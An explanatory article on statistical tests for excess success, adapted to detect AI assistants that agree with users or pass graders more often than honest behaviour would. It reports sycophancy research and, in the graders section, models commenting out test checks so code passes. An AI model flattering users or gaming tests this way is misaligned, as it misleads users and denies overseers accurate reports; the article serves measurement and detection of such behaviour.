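# Statistical tests for suspiciously high agreement between AI assistants and their users or graders

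## The question and the statistics it needs

Tests for excess agreement check whether an AI assistant agrees with its users more often than it would if it answered honestly. The method comes from research on replication, which repeats studies to see whether their results hold up. Statisticians in that field check whether a set of published studies succeeded more often than is plausible given the studies' own numbers. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that agrees with nearly everyone or gets nearly perfect marks from its graders.

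Suppose twenty users each ask an assistant a question and state their own view, and the assistant agrees with all twenty. An honest assistant, one that agrees only as far as the evidence and the merits warrant, would also agree with many of them, because users are often right. If the honest rate of agreement for these users and questions is 75%, the chance of twenty agreements is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If the users are well informed and the honest rate is 95%, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the perfect record is unremarkable. The chance falls below 5% only when the honest rate is under about 86%.

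So the number of agreements can't show whether an assistant agrees too often unless we have an expected rate to compare it with. An exchange counts as agreement if the assistant's answer endorses the view the user has stated or implied. The expected agreement rate is the share of exchanges in which an honest assistant would agree, given the questions and the users. The baseline is the source of that rate, such as accuracy scores or the answers people give to the same questions. Excess agreement is the observed rate minus the expected rate, which is 25 percentage points in the first case above and 5 in the second.

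### What "sycophancy" covers

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the evidence and the merits warrant. Researchers have applied the word to a wide range of behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by what the response favours (the user's position, or the user as a person) and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table shows the number of papers in each cell, and one paper may count in several cells.

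| What the response favours | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Adopts or validates the opinion (30) | Hedges, or picks evidence that leans the user's way (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Shows deference or lowers standards (1) |
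| The user's feelings | Endorses the feelings, warranted or not (11) | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The researchers gave the highest average rating, 2.13, to giving up a correct answer after the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, deferential language only 0.21, and mirroring the user's communication style slightly below zero. The averages were very stable, but individual researchers differed a lot, with a single rater's reliability at 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

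These differences affect benchmark results. SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which scores open-ended personal advice, ranked it the least sycophantic.

A count of agreements mainly captures explicit endorsement of a claim or an opinion. It can include praise, if "I wrote this poem, is it any good?" counts as implying that the poem is good. It misses cases where the assistant leaves out opposing evidence without explicitly agreeing. It also includes a lot of appropriate agreement. The experts rated agreeing with a user who has the facts right as non-sycophantic, at about −0.6 on the scale.

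One way around this last difficulty is to look only at users who are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines an agreement indicator that equals 1 whenever a response endorses the user's stance, true or false, and defines sycophancy as the average of that indicator over prompts whose stance is false. This works on a benchmark, where the false stances are already labelled, but real users' stances usually are not. The alternative is to count every agreement and compare the overall rate with an expected rate.

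### Graders, and gaming them

An AI system can satisfy graders too often, as well as users. A grader is any person, program or model that scores an AI system's output, such as a program that runs unit tests (short automatic checks) on a piece of code. Evaluation gaming is getting a score from a grader in a way that does not show the ability or conduct being tested.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives an example from the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On a coding benchmark, models commented out the checks inside the tests, so that the tests passed whether or not the code worked. At least 0.2% of the logs contained solutions that succeeded this way, so few that they would barely change the pass rate. The center found them by searching the transcripts. The behavior seems to be widespread. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI)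 reports that every model it tested for such shortcuts attempted them.

The same arithmetic applies to graders as to users, with "passes the task" in place of "agrees with the user". Whether twenty passes out of twenty are suspicious depends on how many of those tasks an honest attempt would pass.

### Why agreement might run too high

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of training, human graders compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the assistant to produce responses with a high predicted reward. If graders like agreement for its own sake, this training will favour it.

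The classic evidence that human raters favor responses matching the user's beliefs dates from 2023 and concerns assistants that developers have since replaced. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took 15,000 pairs of responses that human raters had already compared. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more polite, and fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

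Shapira and colleagues show how a modest preference for agreement can produce a large change in behaviour. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible response by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that, before this stage, an assistant endorses the false claim in 10% of its responses to prompts that contain one, and that agreeing responses carry, on average, three times the weight of correcting ones. The rate after training is then (0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90), or 25%. An assistant that starts at 1% ends at only about 3%, so training has little effect if the assistant is already sure of the right answer. The percentages are invented for illustration, but the formula follows from their result.

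In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that learning from preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, but newer evidence makes this less certain. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of their training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

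*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests the opposite. It reports that sycophancy emerges at the preference stage in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same three models. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred responses produced less than half of the increase. Yang and colleagues also saw OLMo 3's sycophancy rise at that stage, by two to four points on all three benchmarks, so the results conflict less than they seem to. They also acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have entered indirectly.

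A test of excess agreement counts agreements whatever their cause, so it can be run without settling this argument. The argument does affect the choice of baseline. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that an earlier version of the same model may be nearly as sycophantic as the finished one, which would make it a convenient but poor stand-in for an honest assistant.

Developers also have a commercial incentive to make assistants sycophantic. People who had received sycophantic answers were more likely to say they would come back, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. But developers have some reason to avoid sycophancy too. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after acknowledging that the model was sycophantic.

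### The statistics, in twenty exchanges

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that the tester keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. Here the null hypothesis is that the assistant is honest and so has a 75% chance of agreeing in each exchange.

If that is true, and if the exchanges do not influence one another, the number of agreements follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k agreements in n exchanges, each with probability p, is

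P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n exchanges are the agreements. With n = 20 and p = 0.75, the likeliest count is 15, with a probability of about 20%. Eighteen agreements have a probability of 6.7%, nineteen 2.1%, and twenty 0.3%.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. No result is more extreme than twenty agreements out of twenty, so the p-value is the probability of that result alone, 0.3%. For nineteen agreements, the tester adds the probabilities of nineteen and twenty and gets 2.4%. For eighteen, the sum is 9.1%. A p-value of 0.3% means that an honest assistant would produce this record about 0.3% of the time. People often misread it as a 0.3% chance that the assistant is honest, but that chance also depends on how common honest assistants are.

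To turn a p-value into a decision, the tester fixes a cutoff in advance, commonly 5%. In this example, the tester then flags an assistant only if it agrees nineteen or twenty times. The false alarm rate, the share of honest assistants that this rule flags, is 2.4%.

Results close to a significance cutoff deserve little trust. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studied how the phrasing of a question affects agreement across 106 models, and repeated the test on 91 of them. Twenty-two changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

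Power is the chance that the test raises an alarm when there is real excess agreement. If an honest assistant would agree 75% of the time and this one agrees 95% of the time, the nineteen-or-twenty rule catches the excess in 74% of tests. If this one agrees 85% of the time, ten points above the honest rate, the rule catches it in only 18%. When the honest rate is itself 95%, a test with a sample of this size can never raise an alarm at a 5% cutoff, because even a perfect record has a p-value of 36%.

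"Power" has a second meaning in this subject that is easy to confuse with the first. In replication research, the power of a study is the chance that it detects the effect being studied. The excess-success test uses estimates of this power to check whether a set of studies has more successes than expected. Twenty studies with 75% power each would all succeed about 0.3% of the time, by the same calculation as before. A study's power corresponds to the expected agreement rate, while the power of the test is still its chance of detecting real excess. A neutral name for a study's power is "success probability", the chance that one study, or one exchange, has the outcome counted as a success.

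The binomial formula also assumes that every exchange has the same success probability, but in practice the probabilities vary. If an honest assistant would agree 95% of the time on ten of the questions and 55% on the other ten, the average is still 75%, but the chance of a perfect record drops from 0.3% to 0.15%. Dependence between exchanges raises that chance much more than this variation lowers it. If all twenty users ask the same question and hold the same view, and the assistant gives them all the same answer, the twenty agreements provide only as much information as one, and an honest assistant would produce them 75% of the time.

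### Separate pieces

No published work appears to have applied the excess-success test, under that name, to agreement between AI assistants and their users. The twenty-exchange figures above are worked examples, not measurements. Papers on other questions contain the parts of such a test.

Researchers regularly use this test on bodies of published research. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) reports a larger number of significant results than the studies' power could explain, whether the true effects were assumed to be small, medium or large. Correcting for the number of comparisons removed the excess under the medium assumption but not under the other two. The conclusion depended on the assumed chance of success, much as the conclusion about twenty agreements depends on the honest rate.

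Subtracting an expected rate from an observed one is also established practice. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) studies which sentences models and readers pick out of a document. Two models overlapped on 62.3% of their choices, but the sentences' position in the text accounted for 42 points of that, leaving an excess of about 20. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used an exact binomial test to compare people's agreement with an AI judge against a fixed baseline of 80%, though the researchers were hoping for high agreement.

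Sycophancy researchers also run significance tests, but usually with a different null hypothesis. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had thirteen models play characters of varying agreeableness and tested whether the models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. Nine models showed this link. Qwen 3 0.6B did not, because it was sycophantic 100% of the time with every character, so its sycophancy could not correlate with agreeableness. Measured against a common expected agreement rate, its excess would be as large as that of any other model in the study.

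## How the excess-success test works

Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding experiments, which founded genetics in the 1850s and 1860s, are a famous early case of data judged too close to theory. Mendel's theory predicts fixed ratios, such as three yellow seeds to every green one, and he counted 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green, a ratio of 3.01 to 1. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, tested whether the counts as a whole strayed from the predicted ratios as much as chance should make them. He used chi-square, which squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Chance alone would give a total of about 84 for Mendel's experiments. The actual total was 41.6, and Fisher put the probability of a total that low at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*,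 recomputed it as 2 in 100,000. Some of the counts even matched a prediction that was slightly wrong. Mendel tested whether a plant with coloured flowers would breed true by growing ten of its offspring and checking that all ten had coloured flowers. A plant that does not breed true passes this test 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so about 222 of the 600 plants he tested for this and other traits should have passed. Mendel apparently overlooked this, expected 200, and reported 201. Fisher suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected", while Pires and Branco attribute the close fit to unconscious bias.

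### Expected and observed successes

Fisher knew what counts to expect because Mendel's theory gave exact ratios. Most theories in psychology or medicine predict only that there will be an effect, not how often studies should detect it. Statisticians can still estimate each study's chance of success and add those chances to get the expected number of successes. Ioannidis and Trikalinos turned this idea into a test in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* (2007). A success is usually a statistically significant result, meaning one with a p-value of 5% or less under the null hypothesis of no effect.

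The tester first chooses a plausible effect size. Psychologists often measure it as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals within a group vary. The effect size and the number of participants determine a study's power. If the true d is 0.5, a study with 32 people in each group has a power of about 50%, and one with 64 in each group about 80%.

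Francis (2013), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, sets out the formulas. For a set of M studies, let βᵢ be the chance that study i misses the effect, so that its power is 1 − βᵢ. The expected number of successes, E, is the sum of the powers:

E = (1 − β₁) + (1 − β₂) + … + (1 − β_M)

The tester then counts the actual successes, O, and measures the gap between O and E with chi-square:

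χ² = (O − E)² / E + (O − E)² / (M − E)

One term covers the successes and the other the failures. Suppose ten studies have 50% power each and eight of them are significant. E is then 5, and χ² is 9/5 + 9/5, or 3.6. If each study had a 50% chance of being significant, the probability of a value at least that large would be 5.8%. Tests for publication bias often use a cutoff of 10%, partly because they have low power, so this set of studies would fail the test.

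Chi-square is an approximation, and for small sets Francis uses an exact method instead. It goes through every possible pattern of successes and failures. If aᵢ is 1 when study i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the probability of a pattern is

Prob(a) = ∏ (1 − βᵢ)^aᵢ × βᵢ^(1 − aᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the studies. In words, each success contributes its power and each failure contributes its chance of missing. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all patterns with O or more successes.

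If three studies have powers of 80%, 60% and 50%, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. The three patterns with exactly two successes have probabilities of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.06. The chance of at least two successes is therefore 0.70, so a result of two out of three is not unusual. When all the powers are equal, the method gives the same answer as the binomial formula. For the ten studies with 50% power, the exact probability of eight or more successes is 5.5%.

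When every study succeeds there is only one pattern to consider, and the p-value is simply the product of the powers:

P = (1 − β₁) × (1 − β₂) × … × (1 − β_M)

This is the same calculation as 0.75²⁰ for the assistant that agreed with all twenty users, except that each factor can now be different.

Researchers can run these calculations in metafor, a package for the statistics language R. Its *Test of Excess Significance* uses the exact method when the sum has at most a million terms, and chi-square otherwise. It can also calculate the "limit estimate", the effect size at which the p-value would be exactly 10%. If the true effect is larger than that, the test gives no reason to find the successes suspicious. The 86% honest rate in the twenty-user example is the same kind of limit, with a 5% cutoff.

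### A worked example

*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* (Francis, Tanzman and Matthews, 2014) illustrates the test with five real experiments, all successful. An experiment often needed several results at once to count as a success, which made success less likely.

| Experiment | What had to happen | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three correlations are all significant | 0.518 |
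| 2 | Three groups differ overall, two particular pairs differ, and the remaining pair does not | 0.482 |
| 3 | Two groups differ | 0.517 |
| 4 | Two groups differ on both of two measures | 0.318 |
| 5 | One factor changes the effect of another, and two particular pairs differ | 0.438 |

The three correlations in experiment 1 had separate chances of success of 0.844, 0.518 and 0.675. Francis and colleagues would have needed the raw data to calculate the chance of all three succeeding together. They used the lowest figure instead, which favours the original researchers because the joint chance cannot be higher than that. For experiments 2 and 4, they simulated 100,000 repetitions and counted how many met every condition. The original researchers had accepted a p-value of 0.09 in experiment 3 as support for their theory, so Francis and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.10 as a success.

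The chance that five experiments like these would all succeed is

0.518 × 0.482 × 0.517 × 0.318 × 0.438 = 0.018

or 1.8%. The sum of the same five numbers is about 2.3, so an unbiased researcher would expect two or three successes. The experiments come from five unrelated articles, so the result has no bearing on any one of them.

Most of these chances are close to 50%, which is typical of a study that only just reaches significance. If the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, a repeat of the study is about as likely to miss significance as to reach it. The chance that four such studies all reach significance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is below the test's 10% cutoff.

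Several studies are likely to all succeed only if each has very high power. Schimmack calculates in *Why most Multiple-Study Articles are False* that five studies each need 96% power to have an 80% chance of all succeeding.

### What the test found in published research

Psychologists became interested in the test after Daryl Bem published an article in 2011 reporting evidence of precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Nine of Bem's ten findings were successes. If each had a 60% chance of success, the probability of nine or more would be about 4.6%. Both Francis and Schimmack concluded that the results were too good to be true. Francis argued that a long run of successful repetitions can itself be a reason for doubt, though many researchers had hoped to settle such claims by repeating the experiments.

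Francis then applied the test to whole journals. *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science* covers articles from 2009 to 2012 and reports problems in 36 of 44 (82%). For *Science*, Francis and colleagues started with all 133 psychology and education articles from 2005 to 2012. Twenty-six had at least four studies, and 18 of those gave enough detail to estimate the chance that all their studies would succeed. That chance was below the 10% cutoff for 15 of the 18 (83%). A 5% cutoff would have flagged nine. One of the 15, an article by Diederik Stapel that was retracted for fraud, had a probability of 7.5%, higher than most of the others. An article on honeybees passed with a probability of 95.7%.

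These results depend on which experiments and tests the analyst includes. Van Boxtel and Koch (2016), in *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, argue that Francis mistakenly flagged their own article because of these choices.

In medicine, researchers usually apply the test to a meta-analysis, which pools many studies of the same question. The 2007 paper found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses. *Risk of cancer in periodontal disease*, a 2026 review, still applies the test with the same 10% cutoff.

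The largest of these applications shows how much the test's result depends on the assumed effect size. Tsilidis, Panagiotou and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases*, examined 4,445 comparisons from 160 meta-analyses. For each meta-analysis, they first assumed that the true effect was the one found in its most precise study, since smaller studies are more prone to exaggerate effects. They then repeated the calculation using the average effect across its studies, weighted by precision.

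| Assumed true effect | Expected successes | Observed successes | Excess, as a share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of the most precise study | 919 | 1,719 | 18 percentage points |
| The average effect | 1,450 | 1,719 | 6 percentage points |

The p-value was below one in a billion whether the expected number of successes was based on the most precise study or on the average effect. But the size of the excess differed by a factor of three, and for some topics the choice changed the conclusion. In one meta-analysis of a bone marrow treatment, 15 of 24 comparisons were significant, compared with about one expected from the most precise study and 14 or 15 from the average effect. Studies of Parkinson's disease had 228 successes in all, more than one expected count (202) but fewer than the other (254).

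Only 39% of the 4,445 comparisons succeeded, so a set of results can contain a large excess of successes even if it is far from perfect. Likewise, an assistant that agrees with its users 60% of the time has an excess of 20 percentage points if the honest rate for their questions is 40%.

The tiny p-values partly reflect the number of comparisons. Replication Index's *The Irony of Testing for Bias with the Same Tools That Created It* (2026) warns that even a trivial bias can be statistically significant in a large literature, so the size of the excess matters more than the p-value. In a small set of comparisons, even a large bias can fail to reach significance, and the median meta-analysis in the animal data had only eight. When the 160 meta-analyses were tested individually, 49 showed an excess under the first assumption and 23 under the second. Tsilidis and colleagues advise against reading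 much into any single result and consider the test most useful for estimating the average bias across a field.

### Why false alarms are rare

In practice, the test flags far fewer honest sets of studies than the roughly one in ten that its 10% cutoff suggests. Francis simulated 1,000 sets of ten honest experiments, with a true effect of 0.5 and between 22 and 42 people in each group, which gives a power of about 50%. The test flagged 55 of the 1,000 sets when he calculated power from the true effect, but only five when he estimated the effect from each set's own results, as a real tester must.

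The number falls from the nominal 100 to 55 because successes come in whole numbers. With ten studies at 50% power, the probability of eight or more successes is 5.5%, and the probability of seven or more is 17%. No threshold gives exactly 10%, so the test has to use the stricter threshold of eight.

The cause of the further drop from 55 to five is more important. The tester uses the same data to count the successes and to estimate how many to expect. Experiments succeed more often when chance makes their effects look large. An honest set with a lucky run of successes therefore also tends to have a high estimated effect, which raises the estimated power and the expected number of successes. In Francis's simulations, the estimated effect ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the true effect was always 0.5.

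Suppose ten experiments with 32 people per group produce eight successes, and the estimated effect is 0.6 instead of the true 0.5. The estimated power is then about 66% instead of 50%. This raises the calculated probability of eight or more successes from 5.5% to more than 25%, so the test does not flag the set.

Estimating power from the reported effects can also hide real bias. Francis ran the simulation again, reporting only the significant experiments in each set. The test flagged 84% of these biased sets when it used the true effect, but 8.5% when it used the estimated effect. The reported experiments had inflated effects, so their estimated power was inflated too, and an unbroken run of successes no longer looked surprising.

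The test is better at detecting some other practices. Francis also simulated researchers who start with 15 people per group and add more until the result is significant or each group reaches 32. These experiments usually stop just after crossing the significance cutoff, so their estimated power is only a little above 50%. With five experiments in a set, the test flagged close to 40% of the sets for all but the smallest effects. Since hiding failures alone would rarely trigger the test, Francis and colleagues think the articles in *Science* probably suffered from several kinds of bias at once.

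A tester can estimate a study's power from its reported effect and sample size, but an exchange between an AI assistant and a user contains nothing similar, so the expected agreement rate has to come from another source. One advantage is that the assistant's extra agreements don't raise the expected rate and hide the excess, as long as the rate is independent of them. But the test also loses its built-in protection against false alarms. If the expected rate is set ten points too low, an honest assistant will appear to agree ten points too often, and collecting more exchanges will make the false result more significant.

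### When the true effects differ

The 2007 test works best when all the studies in a set measure the same effect. Ioannidis and Trikalinos, who proposed the test, called it "ill-advised" to ignore real differences between studies, as Replication Index's *A comparison of The Test of Excessive Significance and the Incredibility Index* notes.

For example, suppose ten small studies each have 12 people per group. In five of them, the true effect is 1.0, which gives a power of about 65%. In the other five there is no effect, and each has a 5% chance of a significant result by luck. Honest researchers would get about 3.5 significant results on average. But a tester who applies the average effect of 0.5 to all ten studies would calculate a power of 22% for each and expect only 2.2 significant results. The difference would look like bias, even though the researchers hid nothing.

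Schimmack's 2012 Incredibility Index estimates each study's power from that study's own result, so it doesn't need to assume that all the studies share one effect size. It then calculates the probability of getting at least as many successes as the set contains. The power estimate for a single study is very unreliable, but the average over many studies is more precise.

This method has its own bias, because its power estimates tend to fall too close to 50%. Studies with a true power of 90% will on average appear to have less, so the expected number of successes will be too low. In Francis's simulations, the test with these estimates gave few false alarms for sets of up to twenty experiments, but too many for larger sets with large effects. Schimmack later replaced the mean of the estimates with their median, which he describes as unbiased.

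Stanley, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance*, take a different approach. Their proportion of statistical significance test (PSST) keeps the average effect but allows the true effects to vary around it. If μ is the average effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and SEᵢ is the standard error of study i (the typical size of its chance error), then the probability that the study finds a significant effect in the expected direction is

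1 − Φ( (1.96 × SEᵢ − μ) / √(SEᵢ² + τ²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example of the ten small studies, μ and τ are both 0.5 and the standard error is about 0.41. The formula gives a probability of 32%, which raises the expected number of successes from 2.2 to 3.2, much closer to the true 3.5.

Stanley and colleagues also propose a second test, based directly on the excess, and a third that combines the two. In their simulations, these tests often did better than two established methods for detecting publication bias.

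Schimmack disagrees about the PSST. *Power Failure*, his April 2026 post on the Replication Index blog, compares it with two other tests. The Incredibility Test is his name for a version of the Incredibility Index that raises an alarm at a 5% cutoff, and the caliper test compares the number of results just above and just below the significance cutoff. The simulated studies had an average effect of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.4 in the true effects, and an average power of about 50%. Each set contained 100 significant results, and Schimmack removed a varying share of the non-significant ones. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm.

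| Non-significant results removed | Incredibility Test | Caliper test | PSST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 80% | 98% | 88% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 98% | 95% |

Schimmack's explanation is that the PSST treats differences between studies as extra uncertainty, which prevents false alarms but also makes real bias harder to detect. The gap at 80% is very large. Still, Schimmack invented the test that performed best, and acknowledges in the post that the simulations are not a complete evaluation. The simulations also used an average power of about 50%, where the tendency of single-study estimates to fall too close to 50% should largely cancel out. The absence of false alarms for the Incredibility Test is therefore weak evidence about sets of studies with high power, where Francis found too many false alarms.

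None of the three tests did well when Schimmack removed only half of the non-significant results. That would leave about 50 of them alongside the 100 significant ones, raising the success rate from 50% to 67%. A tester who knew the true rate was 50% could easily detect this, because the chance of 100 or more successes in 150 studies would be less than 1 in 10,000. The tests miss it because they have to estimate the true rate from the remaining studies.

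## What a result that is too good to be true shows

Data from the Many Labs project made it possible to try the excess-success test on a case where the correct result was known. In the project, 36 laboratories each repeated the same 13 psychology experiments. One experiment, which shows that people take risks to avoid losses but play safe when they stand to gain, reached significance in 31 of the 36 laboratories. In *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test*, Simonsohn (2014), one of the test's main critics, left out the five failures and applied the test to the 31 successes alone. The p-value was 3%, so the test correctly indicated that some results were missing.

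Simonsohn nevertheless called the inference pointless. Nobody publishes every failure, so readers already know that some results are missing. The inference is also about how researchers behave, while the purpose of science is to learn about the world. The effect on risk-taking is real even though five laboratories failed to detect it.

In *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, Etz (2014) also objects that the answer is known in advance. Francis replied in the comments that knowing a whole field is biased doesn't tell readers which articles to doubt. Researchers also tend to deny that their own articles are biased. When Francis flagged an article by Balcetis and Dunning, they called the finding a false alarm, but their reply disclosed a sixth experiment that had just missed significance. Galak and Meyvis, whose article he also flagged, disclosed five unpublished experiments.

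This objection partly holds for AI assistants. Few assistants will agree with their users exactly as often as an honest one would, so the size of any excess matters more than whether one exists. It does not matter that the test describes only behaviour, because the tester wants to know about the assistant's behaviour.

Simonsohn prefers p-curve, which is based on how the significant p-values are distributed. If there is no effect and researchers publish only their lucky results, all p-values between 0 and 5% are equally common. If the effect is real, very small p-values are more common, as they were in the 31 Many Labs results. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, criticize several of the method's properties, including that stronger results can sometimes weaken its conclusion. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in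 practice*, accepts that this can happen but found it in fewer than 3% of simulations.

An exchange with an assistant has no p-value, so testers can't use p-curve on it, but they can similarly ask whether users can learn anything from the assistant's agreement. If 75% of users' views are correct, and an assistant agrees with 95% of the correct views and 60% of the incorrect ones, it agrees with 86% of all views. That is 11 points more than if it agreed with every correct view and no incorrect ones. Its agreement still raises the probability that a view is correct from 75% to 83%, and its disagreement lowers it to 27%, so a clearly sycophantic assistant can still be worth consulting.

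### Size as well as significance

Francis discusses Simonsohn's example of a bias that is statistically significant but trivial, in which 100 experiments each have 97% power. If all 100 succeed, the p-value is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, even though an unbiased set would have only about three failures on average.

Francis accepts the example but argues that nobody could recognise such a case in practice, because the number of missing failures is unknown. There might be five if the true effect is slightly smaller than the published one, or 103 if it is about half as large. There might even be no effect, if the researchers used methods that produce significant results 60% of the time by chance. He therefore recommends treating any set that fails the test as unreliable.

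With an assistant, the tester can usually see both agreements and disagreements, and can estimate the excess by subtraction. The estimate should come with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The table shows three possible results, all with an honest rate of 75%.

| Agreements | p-value | Estimated excess | 95% interval for the excess |
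|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 2.4% | 20 points | 0.1 to 24.9 points |
| 20 of 20 | 0.3% | 25 points | 8 to 25 points |
| 7,600 of 10,000 | about 1% | 1 point | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

The large sample has a lower p-value than the sample with 19 agreements out of 20, but it rules out an excess of more than two points. The small sample is compatible with anything from almost no excess to nearly the largest excess possible. These intervals cover only chance variation in the number of agreements. If the honest rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, the 7,600 agreements are no evidence of sycophancy.

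Measuring the size of the problem can also make a result look worse. In *Francis's Audit of Multiple-Study Articles in Psychological Science in 2009-2012*, Schimmack analyzed the 195 studies in the 44 articles Francis had audited and estimated that exact repeats of the significant ones would succeed 16% of the time, with an interval from 5% to 25%. This is a much more serious finding than the number of articles below a cutoff.

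### Choosing what to test

Francis published a series of critiques in 2012. Most applied the test to a single article or a small group of articles, and nearly all reported a problem. Simonsohn (2012), in *It Does Not Follow*, called these analyses "ironically biased by cherry picking". If Francis tested many articles and wrote up only those that failed, some of the failures could be due to chance.

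The charge divided other researchers. Simonsohn (2012), in *The Greg Francis critiques*, asked a mailing list for comments on a draft. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that it would be hard to find many long series of experiments that passed the test, so Francis had little need to be selective. Francis concedes that his published critiques are a biased sample, but says this matters only to someone who uses them to estimate how common bias is. He points out that a researcher who studies afterimages doesn't have to correct for Simonsohn's tests of whether cloudy weather affects students' choice of college. According to Etz, Simonsohn responded that the critiques are related, since one author used the same test to ask the same question each time.

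Schimmack sides with Francis in *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected*, arguing that choosing which critiques to publish "does not invalidate any particular p-value" but does affect what readers can infer about how common bias is. That is correct, but how far to trust a test result that indicates bias also depends on how common bias is.

For example, a tester might apply the nineteen-or-twenty rule to 100 assistants, of which ten are sycophantic and agree 95% of the time, and 90 are honest and agree 75% of the time. The rule flags about seven of the sycophantic assistants and about two of the honest ones, so roughly a quarter of the flags are false. If only one of the 100 assistants is sycophantic, roughly three-quarters of the flags are false, but a reader who sees only the flags can't tell which case applies.

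Dividing one assistant's exchanges by topic causes the same problem. With twenty exchanges on each of 50 topics, an honest assistant has about a 70% chance of failing the test on at least one topic. Simonsohn (2013) argues in *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)* that developers of new statistical tools should anticipate misuse and build in safeguards. Here, testers can list the assistants and topics in advance, publish every result, and use a stricter cutoff when they run many tests.

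### Sets that end with a failure

The test's formulas assume that researchers fix the number of studies in advance. Morey (2015), in *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis*, argues that they rarely do, and that the expected number of successes is wrong when they don't. Morey simulated a million researchers who each ran experiments with 50% power until one failed, then published everything. About 31,000 ran exactly five experiments. The test predicts an average of 2.5 failures in a set of five, but each of these sets had exactly one, because the first failure ended it.

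Francis replied that the sets of five were themselves selected. Half of the simulated researchers stopped after their first experiment failed. Across all two million experiments, half succeeded, as the test predicts. In Francis's view, a researcher is cherry-picking if they base a theory on four successes out of five and ignore everyone else's failures.

Morey pointed out that Francis usually examined only articles with at least four experiments. If each experiment has 40% power and researchers stop at the first failure or after five experiments, the chance of five straight successes is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Among sets of at least four experiments, however, the chance is 16%.

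Both calculations are correct. The 1% is the chance that a new researcher would get five successes, and the 16% is the chance of finding five successes in a set already known to be long. A tester who looks only at long sets needs the 16% figure.

Chat records can have the same problem if users leave when the assistant disagrees with them. For example, if an honest assistant agrees 75% of the time and users always leave at the first disagreement, the average conversation has three agreements and one disagreement. A tester who counts every exchange gets the right rate, but one who keeps only conversations of ten or more exchanges gets about 92%, which is 17 points too high. Calculating a rate for each conversation and averaging the rates gives 54%, which is too low. Using only the first exchange of each conversation avoids both errors.

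Morey also argues that bias belongs to the process that produces results, so a biased process can produce results that look fine. In an example that Etz recounts, people who try to write random sequences of 0s and 1s switch digits too often, but they may still write 011101000, which switches half the time. Likewise, an assistant might agree too often about politics and too rarely about medicine, yet match the honest rate overall. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Testers can easily ask an assistant new questions, while repeating a psychology experiment takes new participants.

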